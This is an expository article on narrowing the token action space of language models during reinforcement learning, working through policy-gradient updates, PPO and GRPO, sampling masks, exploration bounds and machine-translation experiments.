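# Restricting the Action Space of Language Models in Reinforcement Learning

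## What is the action space of a language model in reinforcement learning?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. To write a response, the model samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first train a model to predict human-written text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a simple check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences.

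Reinforcement learning developed around problems such as games and robot control, in which an agent repeatedly faces a situation and picks an action. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can choose from at one step. A video game may offer a dozen or so joystick moves, while a language model can by default choose any token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. At any given point in a sentence, nearly all of those tokens would be nonsense. Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the choice, mostly in the hope of making training faster or steadier. The benefits and harms of a restriction depend on how training changes the probabilities of tokens, including those the model almost never picks.

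### Text generation as a decision process

The standard formulation treats text generation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choice. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The model itself is the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The transition appends the chosen token to the state, so the only randomness comes from sampling the token. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, when the whole response gets its score. Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8 and the model writes "The answer is 56" and stops. If each word and the number take one token, the response consists of five actions, counting the end token, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

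Vocabularies differ in size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

An action can also be a whole response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this is more natural, with the prompt as the only state, because only complete responses earn a reward. The choice changes the basic update little, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and raising it amounts to raising that of each token. The size of the action space changes much more. With a vocabulary of size V and responses of length l, there are V^l possible responses, whereas a token-by-token formulation has V choices at each of l steps, which *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) counts as growth of V × l.

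### One update, worked through

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of them all. A policy gradient method then samples a token and adjusts the model in the direction that raises the token's log-probability, multiplied by the advantage A, which is how much better the result was than some baseline. For a sampled token a, the gradient on the logits is

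A(e_a − π)

where π is the list of current probabilities and e_a is a list with a 1 in the place of the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. In other words, as Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, spells out, the logit of the sampled token moves by A times one minus its probability, and the logit of every other token moves the opposite way by A times its own probability. The changes always sum to zero.

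For example, in a state where the model has just finished a line of arithmetic, it might give "So" a probability of 0.6, "Thus" 0.3 and "But" 0.09. The remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens, called the tail, which each have a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. With an advantage of +1, the logits change as follows.

| Sampled token | "So" | "Thus" | "But" | Whole tail, summed | Length of the update |
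|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| "Thus" | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| "But" | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.91 | −0.01 | 1.13 |
| One tail token | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.09 | +0.99 | 1.21 |

With an advantage of −1, every sign flips. The last column is the length of the whole vector of changes, which by Li's formula equals |A| times the square root of 1 − 2π_a + Σπ², where Σπ², the sum of all the squared probabilities, is about 0.458 here. An unlikely token, once sampled, therefore produces the largest update in the table, more than twice the size of the update for "So". However, the model samples a tail token only once in a hundred draws, and any particular one once in five million. A tail token that the model did not sample moves by only 2 × 10⁻⁷.

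A token's probability can change even when its logit barely moves, because the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens. If "So" gets an advantage of +1 and the logits move by the full amounts in the first row (a far bigger step than anyone would take in practice), the probabilities become roughly 0.74 for "So", 0.18 for "Thus" and 0.07 for "But". The sum grows, so the tail falls from 0.010 to 0.008 although its logits barely move.

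The model computes the logits by multiplying the output of its last layer by a large matrix with one row for each token. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the same vector, e_a − π multiplied by a coefficient, for GRPO, a current algorithm, and then uses it to derive the update to that matrix. The update changes each row in proportion to its token's entry in the vector. Since all states use the same matrix, a change made in one state also affects others.

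### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate the field, and they differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual score from a partial response, and measures results against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, scores them, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four fail, the scores are equal and every advantage is zero. DeepSeek used groups of 64, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on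 MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. A stray tail token in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. GRPO is still used at large scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training a later DeepSeek model with a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

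Generating text is slow, so developers usually sample a large batch of responses, or rollouts, and make several updates from it. After the first update, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that sampled the responses. Han and Hu point out that sampling and training also usually run on separate software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. To correct for these differences, developers weight each sample by the probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A ratio for the whole response is a product over all its tokens, so small errors compound. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token, which is much more stable numerically. Han and Hu explain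 that this corrects only the choice of token in each state, so the distribution of states still comes from the older policy.

Both algorithms also clip the ratio, r. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposes maximising the smaller of rA and the same product with r confined to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with a suggested ε of 0.2. In the running example, a positive advantage then stops pushing "So" upwards once its probability reaches 0.72, "Thus" once it reaches 0.36, and a tail token once it reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Clipping removes the incentive to go further on that sample, but updates from other samples can still move the probability past the limit.

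How much clipping matters seems to depend on the setting. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint. Ahmadian and colleagues, who trained language models on human preferences, found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference. They attribute this to language models starting from a good policy and changing slowly, whereas the robot controllers started from scratch. But they took only two gradient steps on each batch, in fairly short runs. Training for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran for thousands of steps, kept clipping, and needed several other measures to stay stable.

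The other common restraint is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PPO for language models subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token, where π and π_ref are the probabilities the policy and the reference model give that token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective. DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that for some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can give better results.

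### How many choices are there really?

The nominal action space in the example contains 50,003 possible choices, but the model seems to use only two or three. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this smaller, effective action space in a Llama model that had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and had learned from examples to follow instructions. After the first token, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

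Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise such a distribution with a single number, the branching factor. They average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the length of the response, then exponentiate. The result is the number of equally likely options that would carry the same uncertainty. For the single state in the example, it is about 2.8. They compared Llama models before and after alignment tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and found that tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. These figures leave out most of the tail because the experiments sampled only from the most likely tokens making up 90% of the probability. They show how few likely options a model has, but provide little evidence about how the rest of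 the vocabulary affects training.

The space of whole responses is much larger than either of these. If every state looked like the example, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Counting only the 2.8 effective choices at each step would still give 2.8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Allowing only three options at each step would leave 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. So a drastic cut in the tokens allowed at each step can still leave an immense number of possible responses, though it may well remove a particular one that mattered.

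### Truncated sampling

Users of language models excluded unlikely tokens when generating text long before anyone did so in training. The usual rules are top-k, top-p (also known as nucleus sampling) and min-p. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most likely token's. Each rule then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

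| Rule | Tokens kept in the example | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | "So", "Thus" | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | "So", "Thus", "But", one tail token | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09, about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | "So", "Thus" | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | "So", "Thus", "But" | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 |
| Top-p, p = 0.995 | "So", "Thus", "But", 25,000 tail tokens | 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, and 0.005 for the tail |
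| Min-p, fraction 0.1 (cut-off 0.06) | "So", "Thus", "But" | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 (cut-off 0.12) | "So", "Thus" | 0.67, 0.33 |

Top-k does not account for the shape of the distribution, so with k = 4 it admits a token that should be excluded. Top-p causes no problem at 0.95 but admits half the tail at 0.995. Min-p would admit tail tokens only if its fraction were lowered to about one three-millionth. A real tail is not flat like this one, so the number of admitted tokens would change less abruptly as the settings change.

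Truncation matters more when developers raise the temperature, usually to get more varied responses. The temperature divides all the logits before the softmax, so raising it evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 1.2, the tail's share in the example grows from 1% to 10%. At 2 it reaches 93%, because the tail contains so many tokens.

These rules are all masks, which are rules that set some tokens' probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a mask from the top-k tokens. It applies the mask both when the model samples and when the algorithm computes the update, to avoid a support mismatch, in which the two steps use different sets of tokens.

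### Penalties, masks and other restrictions

A mask differs from even a very strong KL penalty because no reward can outweigh it. Suppose that training has raised the probability of one tail token from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 13.1. With β = 0.03, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues used for a summarisation task, the penalty deducts 0.39 from the reward whenever the model writes the token. If the token reliably adds one point of reward, writing it still increases the total. A mask sets the token's probability to zero and blocks the gradient to its logit, so training cannot raise the probability while the mask excludes the token.

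Removing the entire tail eliminates 50,000 of the 50,003 options, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A penalty on this divergence would barely increase, so a small divergence from the reference model is not evidence that the model can still produce everything it once could.

Masking is one of several ways to restrict the action space. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) divides methods into those that keep the full vocabulary (128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3), those that constrain it, and those that use actions other than tokens. Its constrained class consists of masks that enforce a grammar or a list of valid function names. Masks built from the model's own probabilities, such as the one Pang and colleagues use, also belong in this class. The non-token class includes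 latent actions, a small learned set of codes that steer the text the model then writes.

Whole commands are harder to classify. The survey puts systems that type out commands such as "Search" or "Click" under the full vocabulary, correctly, because those models generate each command token by token and could write something else at any point. But a designer can also restrict the model to a fixed list of commands. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the model scores each permitted command by multiplying the probabilities of the command's tokens, and a softmax over the logarithms of those scores gives the policy. The action space is then the list itself, but scoring requires a separate pass through the model for every command on it. Closed command lists are therefore a third family of restriction, alongside masks on tokens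 and latent actions.

The survey calls the standard formulation, including the full vocabulary, "a reasonable default, not a constraint", because models trained this way have done well and developers don't have to engineer anything for particular tasks. These reasons suggest that a restriction isn't necessary, but they leave open whether the same models would have learned faster or more steadily with fewer tokens to choose from. The survey also says that grammar masks guarantee well-formed output and that latent actions have so far been tested only on models of moderate size.

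## Does a large vocabulary make learning slow?

Training can be slow because each response takes a long time to process, or because the model needs many responses before it improves. A large vocabulary makes each response slower to process, since the model has to compute a probability for every token. Researchers disagree about whether it also increases the number of responses needed. The usual argument that it does comes from the theory of learning from scratch, but language models are already pretrained when reinforcement learning begins.

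### Bounds on exploration

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses. If only one were right and the learner had no information about which one, it would have to try them more or less one by one.

Theorists measure the cost of such searches by regret, the total reward a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves that for every algorithm there is some problem on which regret is at least

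√(H³SAT) / (48√6)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same result as √(H²SAT), up to a constant, because it counts single steps instead of episodes. The average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to √(A/T). So with 100 times as many actions, the learner needs 100 times as many episodes to get the bound down to the same level.

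The bound is a worst-case result. Its proof uses a problem in which one action is slightly better in one state at one step, and the learner can't infer where from anything it sees elsewhere. A pretrained model, by contrast, starts with strong and mostly sensible preferences, and its states share parameters, so what it learns in one context carries over to others. The bound also applies only when T is at least HSA. In text generation every partial response is a separate state, so even for two-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000, this condition requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes. For responses of ordinary length, no training run could come close to the required number.

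Results on policy gradients are closer to what developers run. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the speed of learning depends on the probability of the best action during training. If the policy starts uniform over K actions, that probability never falls below 1/K, so the guarantee gets weaker as K grows. But the starting policy can matter a great deal even with few actions. In an example with three actions, two runs started with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action. The run that started with 0.05 on the best action and 0.01 on the second-best was close to optimal after 100 updates. The run with those two probabilities swapped first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

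That example uses exact gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) covers learning from sampled actions in a problem with a single state. The expected shortfall after t updates is at most C/t, with

C = 80 K^(3/2) R³ / (Δ² E[c²])

Here R is the largest possible reward, Δ is the gap in reward between actions, and c is the lowest probability of the best action at any point in training. The factor K^(3/2) is large for a vocabulary of 100,000, but it comes entirely from the step size, which the proof sets in proportion to K^(−3/2) to be safe. With R and Δ both equal to 1, that step size would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which nobody would use. The result is also an upper bound, so it doesn't show that learning is that slow. For a uniform start, c is at most 1/K, but in a pretrained model it has little to do with K.

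### One reward for many tokens

A pass-or-fail score at the end of a response does not show which tokens contributed to a success. It carries at most one bit of information, regardless of the response's length.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that training a verifier, a model that judges chains of reasoning, can require more examples with feedback on the outcome than with feedback on every step. The factor grows as n/ln n, where n is the number of steps, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof constructs n text generators that reach the right final answer equally often but each have a raised error rate at a different step, so final answers alone can't tell them apart. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the data cover the relevant responses well enough, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to factors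 polynomial in the number of steps. The two results are compatible, since n/ln n is smaller than n. Both penalties depend on the length of the response, not on how many tokens the model could have chosen from, so a smaller vocabulary wouldn't remove them.

### Tail tokens in a long response

The tail could slow learning more directly, by spoiling responses that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the tail has a total probability of 0.1% at each step. A response of 1,000 tokens avoids it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 63% of such responses contain at least one tail token. The share is about 10% for responses of 100 tokens and almost 100% for responses of 10,000. These percentages depend only on the tail's total probability, so they are the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 tokens share the 0.1%.

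But unlikely tokens are often fine. A rare name, an unusual synonym or a particular digit may be in the tail and still fit. The model also reads what it has already written, so it can continue sensibly after an odd word or correct a slip, and many tokens don't affect the final answer. If one tail token in ten ruined the response, the tail would ruin about 10% of 1,000-token responses, not 63%. If every tail token did, only one in 22,000 responses of 10,000 tokens would avoid being ruined. Models do solve problems in responses of this length, so many tail tokens are probably harmless, unless the tails hold much less than 0.1% of the probability.

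There is some indirect evidence that the disturbance is temporary. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, and that inserting unexpected text raises it only near the insertion. But a model with few likely options may still be heading toward a wrong answer.

### Early experiments in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of large vocabularies years before today's assistants existed. Their models were small, and they mostly scored translations by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. They commonly used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method.

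In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018) restricted the vocabulary separately for each input. They trained a second network to predict from the source sentence which words its translation would contain, and let the translation model use only the 1,000 most likely words, both in training and afterwards. They did the same for image captions. On most datasets, the list contained about 95% of the words in the reference outputs. For the training sentences, they made sure it contained all of them, so the list included some information about the correct output.

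On the largest dataset, two million English–Japanese sentence pairs with a vocabulary of 70,668, using the short list cut the time for one pass of reinforcement learning from 636 minutes to 231 and peak memory use by 56%. BLEU was 40.10 with the short list and 39.84 without. On a small captioning dataset with a vocabulary of 4,521, the time fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 minutes.

These savings are in time per pass and don't show that the model learned from fewer examples. Part of the gap on the large dataset came from having to split each batch, because the full-vocabulary model didn't fit in memory. The savings would be proportionally smaller today. The researchers' network had layers only 512 units wide, so computing tens of thousands of word scores was a large part of the work. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 and layers 4,096 wide, the output matrix holds only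 about 7% of the parameters.

One of Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's experiments does bear on the number of examples. When they cut pretraining short, the restricted model learned more from reinforcement learning than the full one, although both scored very low because so few outputs earned any reward. This result is expected under the exploration argument, since having fewer words to choose from should help more when the starting model is weaker.

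The next year, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) reported a much more pessimistic result in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. REINFORCE made the target the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The model kept sampling tokens that were already likely, and the rewards for those tokens made them even more likely. In a real translation system, when the top-ranked token was wrong, the correct one was outside the top three about half the time.

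Choshen and colleagues then trained that system with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, which contains no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from the distribution becoming more peaked and had little to do with the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the test had left the model little to learn. They too found small gains, from 34.12 to at most 34.68 BLEU, when they trained a German–English system further on the kind of text it already knew. But when they moved a system to a new kind of text, the policy gradient raised BLEU from 20.35 to as much as 24.86, and minimum risk training, a related method that compares several sampled translations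 of each sentence, raised it to 27.08. A constant reward gave no improvement. Subtracting the average reward, which made worse-than-average translations less probable, added almost two BLEU points. Correct tokens also moved up from low ranks, especially when the researchers sampled at a higher temperature.

So the results of Choshen and colleagues seem to come largely from rewards that were never negative and a task with little left to learn. A large vocabulary did not prevent substantial gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer still agree with them that all of these methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn a reward.

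### A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens

Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), a team that included three of the four 2019 researchers, tested vocabulary size directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained pairs of systems to translate four languages into English. In each pair, one system had an output vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and the other had 1,000. The small vocabulary was made of shorter pieces of words, not created by masking the large one, so the system could still spell out longer words using more tokens. Both systems first learned from human translations and then had minimum risk training, with BLEU as the reward.

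| BLEU | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary, before reinforcement learning | 25.07 | 15.16 | 16.67 | 12.76 |
| Large vocabulary, after | 25.67 | 15.33 | 16.90 | 12.98 |
| Gain | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 tokens, before reinforcement learning | 21.83 | 13.79 | 14.63 | 10.37 |
| 1,000 tokens, after | 23.23 | 14.62 | 15.73 | 11.96 |
| Gain | 1.40 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 1.59 |

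The average gain was 1.23 points with the small vocabulary and 0.31 with the large one. The team also recorded where the model ranked the correct token before and after reinforcement learning. With the small vocabulary, the correct token moved up towards first place, so it appeared less often at 83 of the first 100 ranks. With the large vocabulary, it appeared less often at only two of them. The shift into first place was more than twice as large with the small vocabulary.

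This is the best evidence that a large action space slows learning, but it has at least two problems. First, the small-vocabulary systems were worse to begin with, so they had more to gain, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer had shown how much that matters. The small-vocabulary systems also started with a less peaked distribution, so they explored more. In every language, the small-vocabulary system ended up below the large-vocabulary system that had no reinforcement learning. Second, it isn't clear that the search space got smaller. If a sentence takes 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 10¹¹² possible sequences of that length, compared with 10¹²⁰ if the same sentence takes 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000.

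The team's second experiment avoids both problems by keeping the vocabulary the same and changing how much learning about one token carries over to similar ones. If two tokens have similar rows in the output matrix, learning about one changes the layers below in nearly the same way as learning about the other.

In a simple simulation, Yehudai and colleagues made 400 copies of each of ten actions and gave a network the resulting 4,000 choices. When copies of the same action started with identical rows, the network learned faster than from a random start, although the rows contained no information about which actions were rewarded. Freezing those rows, so that training couldn't make them differ, sped up learning further. Freezing random rows prevented the network from learning the task.

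For translation they took the rows from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, along with its vocabulary of 30,526 tokens.

| BLEU | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rows, before reinforcement learning | 22.38 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.60 |
| Ordinary rows, after | 23.19 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.66 |
| Ordinary rows, frozen, after | 23.14 | 16.04 | 17.78 | 13.18 |
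| BERT rows, before reinforcement learning | 23.46 | 16.59 | 18.14 | 14.15 |
| BERT rows, after | 24.44 | 17.04 | 18.68 | 14.37 |
| BERT rows, frozen, after | 24.71 | 17.37 | 18.30 | 14.55 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 1.5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. About 1.1 points of that came from BERT's rows improving the system before reinforcement learning started. Reinforcement learning itself added an average of 0.22 points with ordinary rows and 0.65 with frozen BERT rows. Two professional translators also preferred the new system in all four languages.

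Reinforcement learning became about three times as effective while the number of tokens stayed the same. This result counts against the nominal size of the action space as the main obstacle. It also shows why the classical bounds are a poor guide here, since they assume the learner must learn about each action separately.

### Is the action space already small?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue instead that pretraining has already restricted the action space, because the 16 likeliest tokens had more than 90% of the probability in the measurement described above. They also found that the largest drop in uncertainty comes right after the first token. Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE was too noisy for large action spaces such as language, but Ahmadian and colleagues replied that those failures involved models with random or weak initializations.

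If that is right, the machinery that PPO uses to reduce noise is unnecessary. They first varied the PPO setting that trades noise in the advantage against bias, meaning systematic error. The noisiest, least biased setting gave the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as bias increased. They then compared PPO with a version of REINFORCE that treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards. Another language model, GPT-4, compared each method's outputs with reference responses. On summarisation, REINFORCE won 70.7% of these comparisons and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue, REINFORCE won 37.9% and PPO 29.2% with one model, and 55.3% and 32.0% with another. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. With four samples per prompt, it won 77.9% on summarisation, and 43.7%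 and 64.1% on dialogue with the same two models.

These results show that a simple, noisy method can work with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. They don't show that the tail is harmless, because nobody removed it for comparison. The responses were short, and the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. PPO may also have been a weak baseline. Its dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

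Concentrating probability on a few tokens keeps the model from trying many nonsensical ones, but it also caused the simulated learner of Choshen and colleagues to get stuck when the right token was not among the most probable.

### Vocabulary size, tail or starting model?

More recent theory focuses on the starting model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of any response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. This is roughly how many responses one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. The best policy here is the one that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. This penalty keeps the coefficient at or below e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward.

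They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can only sample from the model must draw about as many samples as the coefficient, unless it checks the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can learn with far fewer reward checks, but it doesn't need less sampling. PPO and similar methods don't seek out such responses. The proofs assume that training adjusts only the equivalent of the last layer, which is at best an approximation of how developers train language models.

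Vocabulary size does not appear in the coefficient. Suppose only one response is right, and it is 100 tokens long. A model that gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.99 will write it about once in three attempts. At 0.9 it takes about 38,000 attempts, and at 0.5 about 10³⁰. These figures are the same for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm that can return to any partial response and explore from there, which they call a proof of concept. The computation it needs depends on the largest ratio at any single token, not on vocabulary size. That ratio can be 2 when the ratio for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) likewise concludes that the probability a pretrained model gives to good responses is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed.

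The same arithmetic limits how much removing the tail could raise the success rate. If a mask removes 0.1% of the probability at each step, every remaining 1,000-token response becomes 1/0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. The success rate can rise by at most that factor, and by less if some of the removed responses were successful. With a tail of 1%, the limit is about 23,000, so a mask could in principle raise the success rate enormously for long responses from a model with a thick tail.

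The speed of learning therefore seems to depend most on the quality of the starting model, and second on the tail's total probability, which matters more in longer responses. Nominal vocabulary size mainly affects the amount of computation per token, except in a model that starts close to random. The evidence for this ranking is partly theoretical, because no experiment here changed the vocabulary size while keeping the starting model equally good. Yehudai and colleagues came closest. The 2023 command-scoring study varied the number of actions, but only between 3, 6 and 9.

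## Why do unlikely tokens make training unstable?

In reinforcement learning on language models, the reward sometimes rises for a while, then abruptly falls and doesn't recover, which researchers call collapse. The most direct experiment on the cause of collapse traced it to high-probability tokens, but several researchers blame unlikely ones, for four main reasons: unlikely tokens make the updates noisier, the sampling and training programs assign them different probabilities, clipping treats them differently from common tokens, and a bonus meant to encourage exploration can make them more probable. The noise is too small to explain much. The other three problems are real, but developers can reduce each of them without removing any tokens.

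### Noise in the updates

The update for a sampled token a is A(e_a − π). If the advantage A stays fixed, the average update over the model's own samples is zero, because the average of e_a is π. The total variance is then just the average squared length of the update. For token a the squared length is A²(1 − 2π_a + Σπ²). Averaging this over all tokens, each weighted by its probability, turns the 2π_a into 2Σπ² and leaves

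total variance = A²(1 − Σπ²)

In the running example, with A = 1, this is 0.542. The table shows where it comes from.

| Token | Probability | Squared length of update | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.6 | 0.26 | 28.6% |
| "Thus" | 0.3 | 0.86 | 47.5% |
| "But" | 0.09 | 1.28 | 21.2% |
| Any tail token | 0.01 in total | 1.46 | 2.7% |

Despite their long updates, tail tokens account for little of the variance.

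Keeping only the top K tokens always lowers the variance because it raises Σπ², the sum of the squared token probabilities. Let m be the total probability of the tokens that the mask removes, S the sum of the squared probabilities of the kept tokens, and q the smallest kept probability, all before rescaling. Rescaling turns S into S/(1 − m)², an increase of S(2m − m²)/(1 − m)². Every kept token has a probability of at least q, so S is at least q(1 − m) and the increase is at least 2qm. The mask also takes the squares of the removed probabilities out of Σπ², but none of those probabilities exceeds q, so their squares add up to at most qm. Σπ² therefore rises. Since S can't exceed (1 − m)², the variance falls by at most (2m − m²)A², which is about 2mA² when m is small.

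In the example, the variance falls from 0.542 to 0.533. Increasing the batch size by 2% would reduce it by about as much.

Removing the tail reduces variance by a larger fraction when the model is nearly certain. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and the tail has the rest, the variance is only 0.002, and removing the tail eliminates it. But most of the noise in a response comes from steps where the model is unsure. If 80% of the steps were nearly certain and 20% looked like the running example, removing the tail would lower the average variance by about 3%. Pang and colleagues list lower variance as one benefit of their mask, but a reduction this small is unlikely to determine whether a run collapses.

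This calculation assumes that the advantage doesn't depend on the token and that the program computing the update uses exactly the same probabilities the token was sampled from. The second assumption fails in most large training runs.

### Sampling and training software

Most developers sample with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with software built for precision, such as Megatron. The two programs compute different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each operation, so the order affects the result of a long sum. The sampling program often also stores some intermediate numbers less precisely.

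Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, argue that these differences do most of their damage in the tail. They treat the disagreement as an error of at most ε on each logit. Raising a token's own logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that amount, where p is its probability. Raising another token's logit lowers it by that other token's probability times the amount. In the worst case, the token's own logit is off by ε in one direction and all the others are off by ε in the opposite direction. Each of the two effects then contributes ε(1 − p), so

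error in log-probability ≤ 2ε(1 − p)

The bound is exact only in the limit of small ε. With ε = 0.05, it gives 0.04 for "So", 0.07 for "Thus", 0.091 for "But" and 0.1 for a tail token. The permitted error grows as tokens get rarer but soon levels off, so a token with a probability of 1% has almost the same bound as one with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Li and colleagues' bound therefore doesn't support their description of the tail as a region of "unbounded divergence". It is a reason to be wary of any token that the model is unsure about, not only the extremely rare ones.

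The second argument is that the errors don't cancel out. When the sampling program overestimates a token's probability, it also draws that token more often, so sampled tokens tend to be overestimated ones. For random logit errors with variance σ², the most likely overestimate is about σ²(1 − 2p + Σπ²), which is σ² times the squared length in the table above. That is about 1.46σ² for a tail token and 0.26σ² for "So". Log-probabilities add up over a response, so these small biases do too, and the probability ratio of a long response can end up far from 1. Without a correction, the updates are biased. Multiplying by the ratio removes the bias but makes the updates very noisy. By this formula, however, tail tokens in the running example account for only 2.7% of the accumulated bias, the same share as in the table, because the model rarely samples them.

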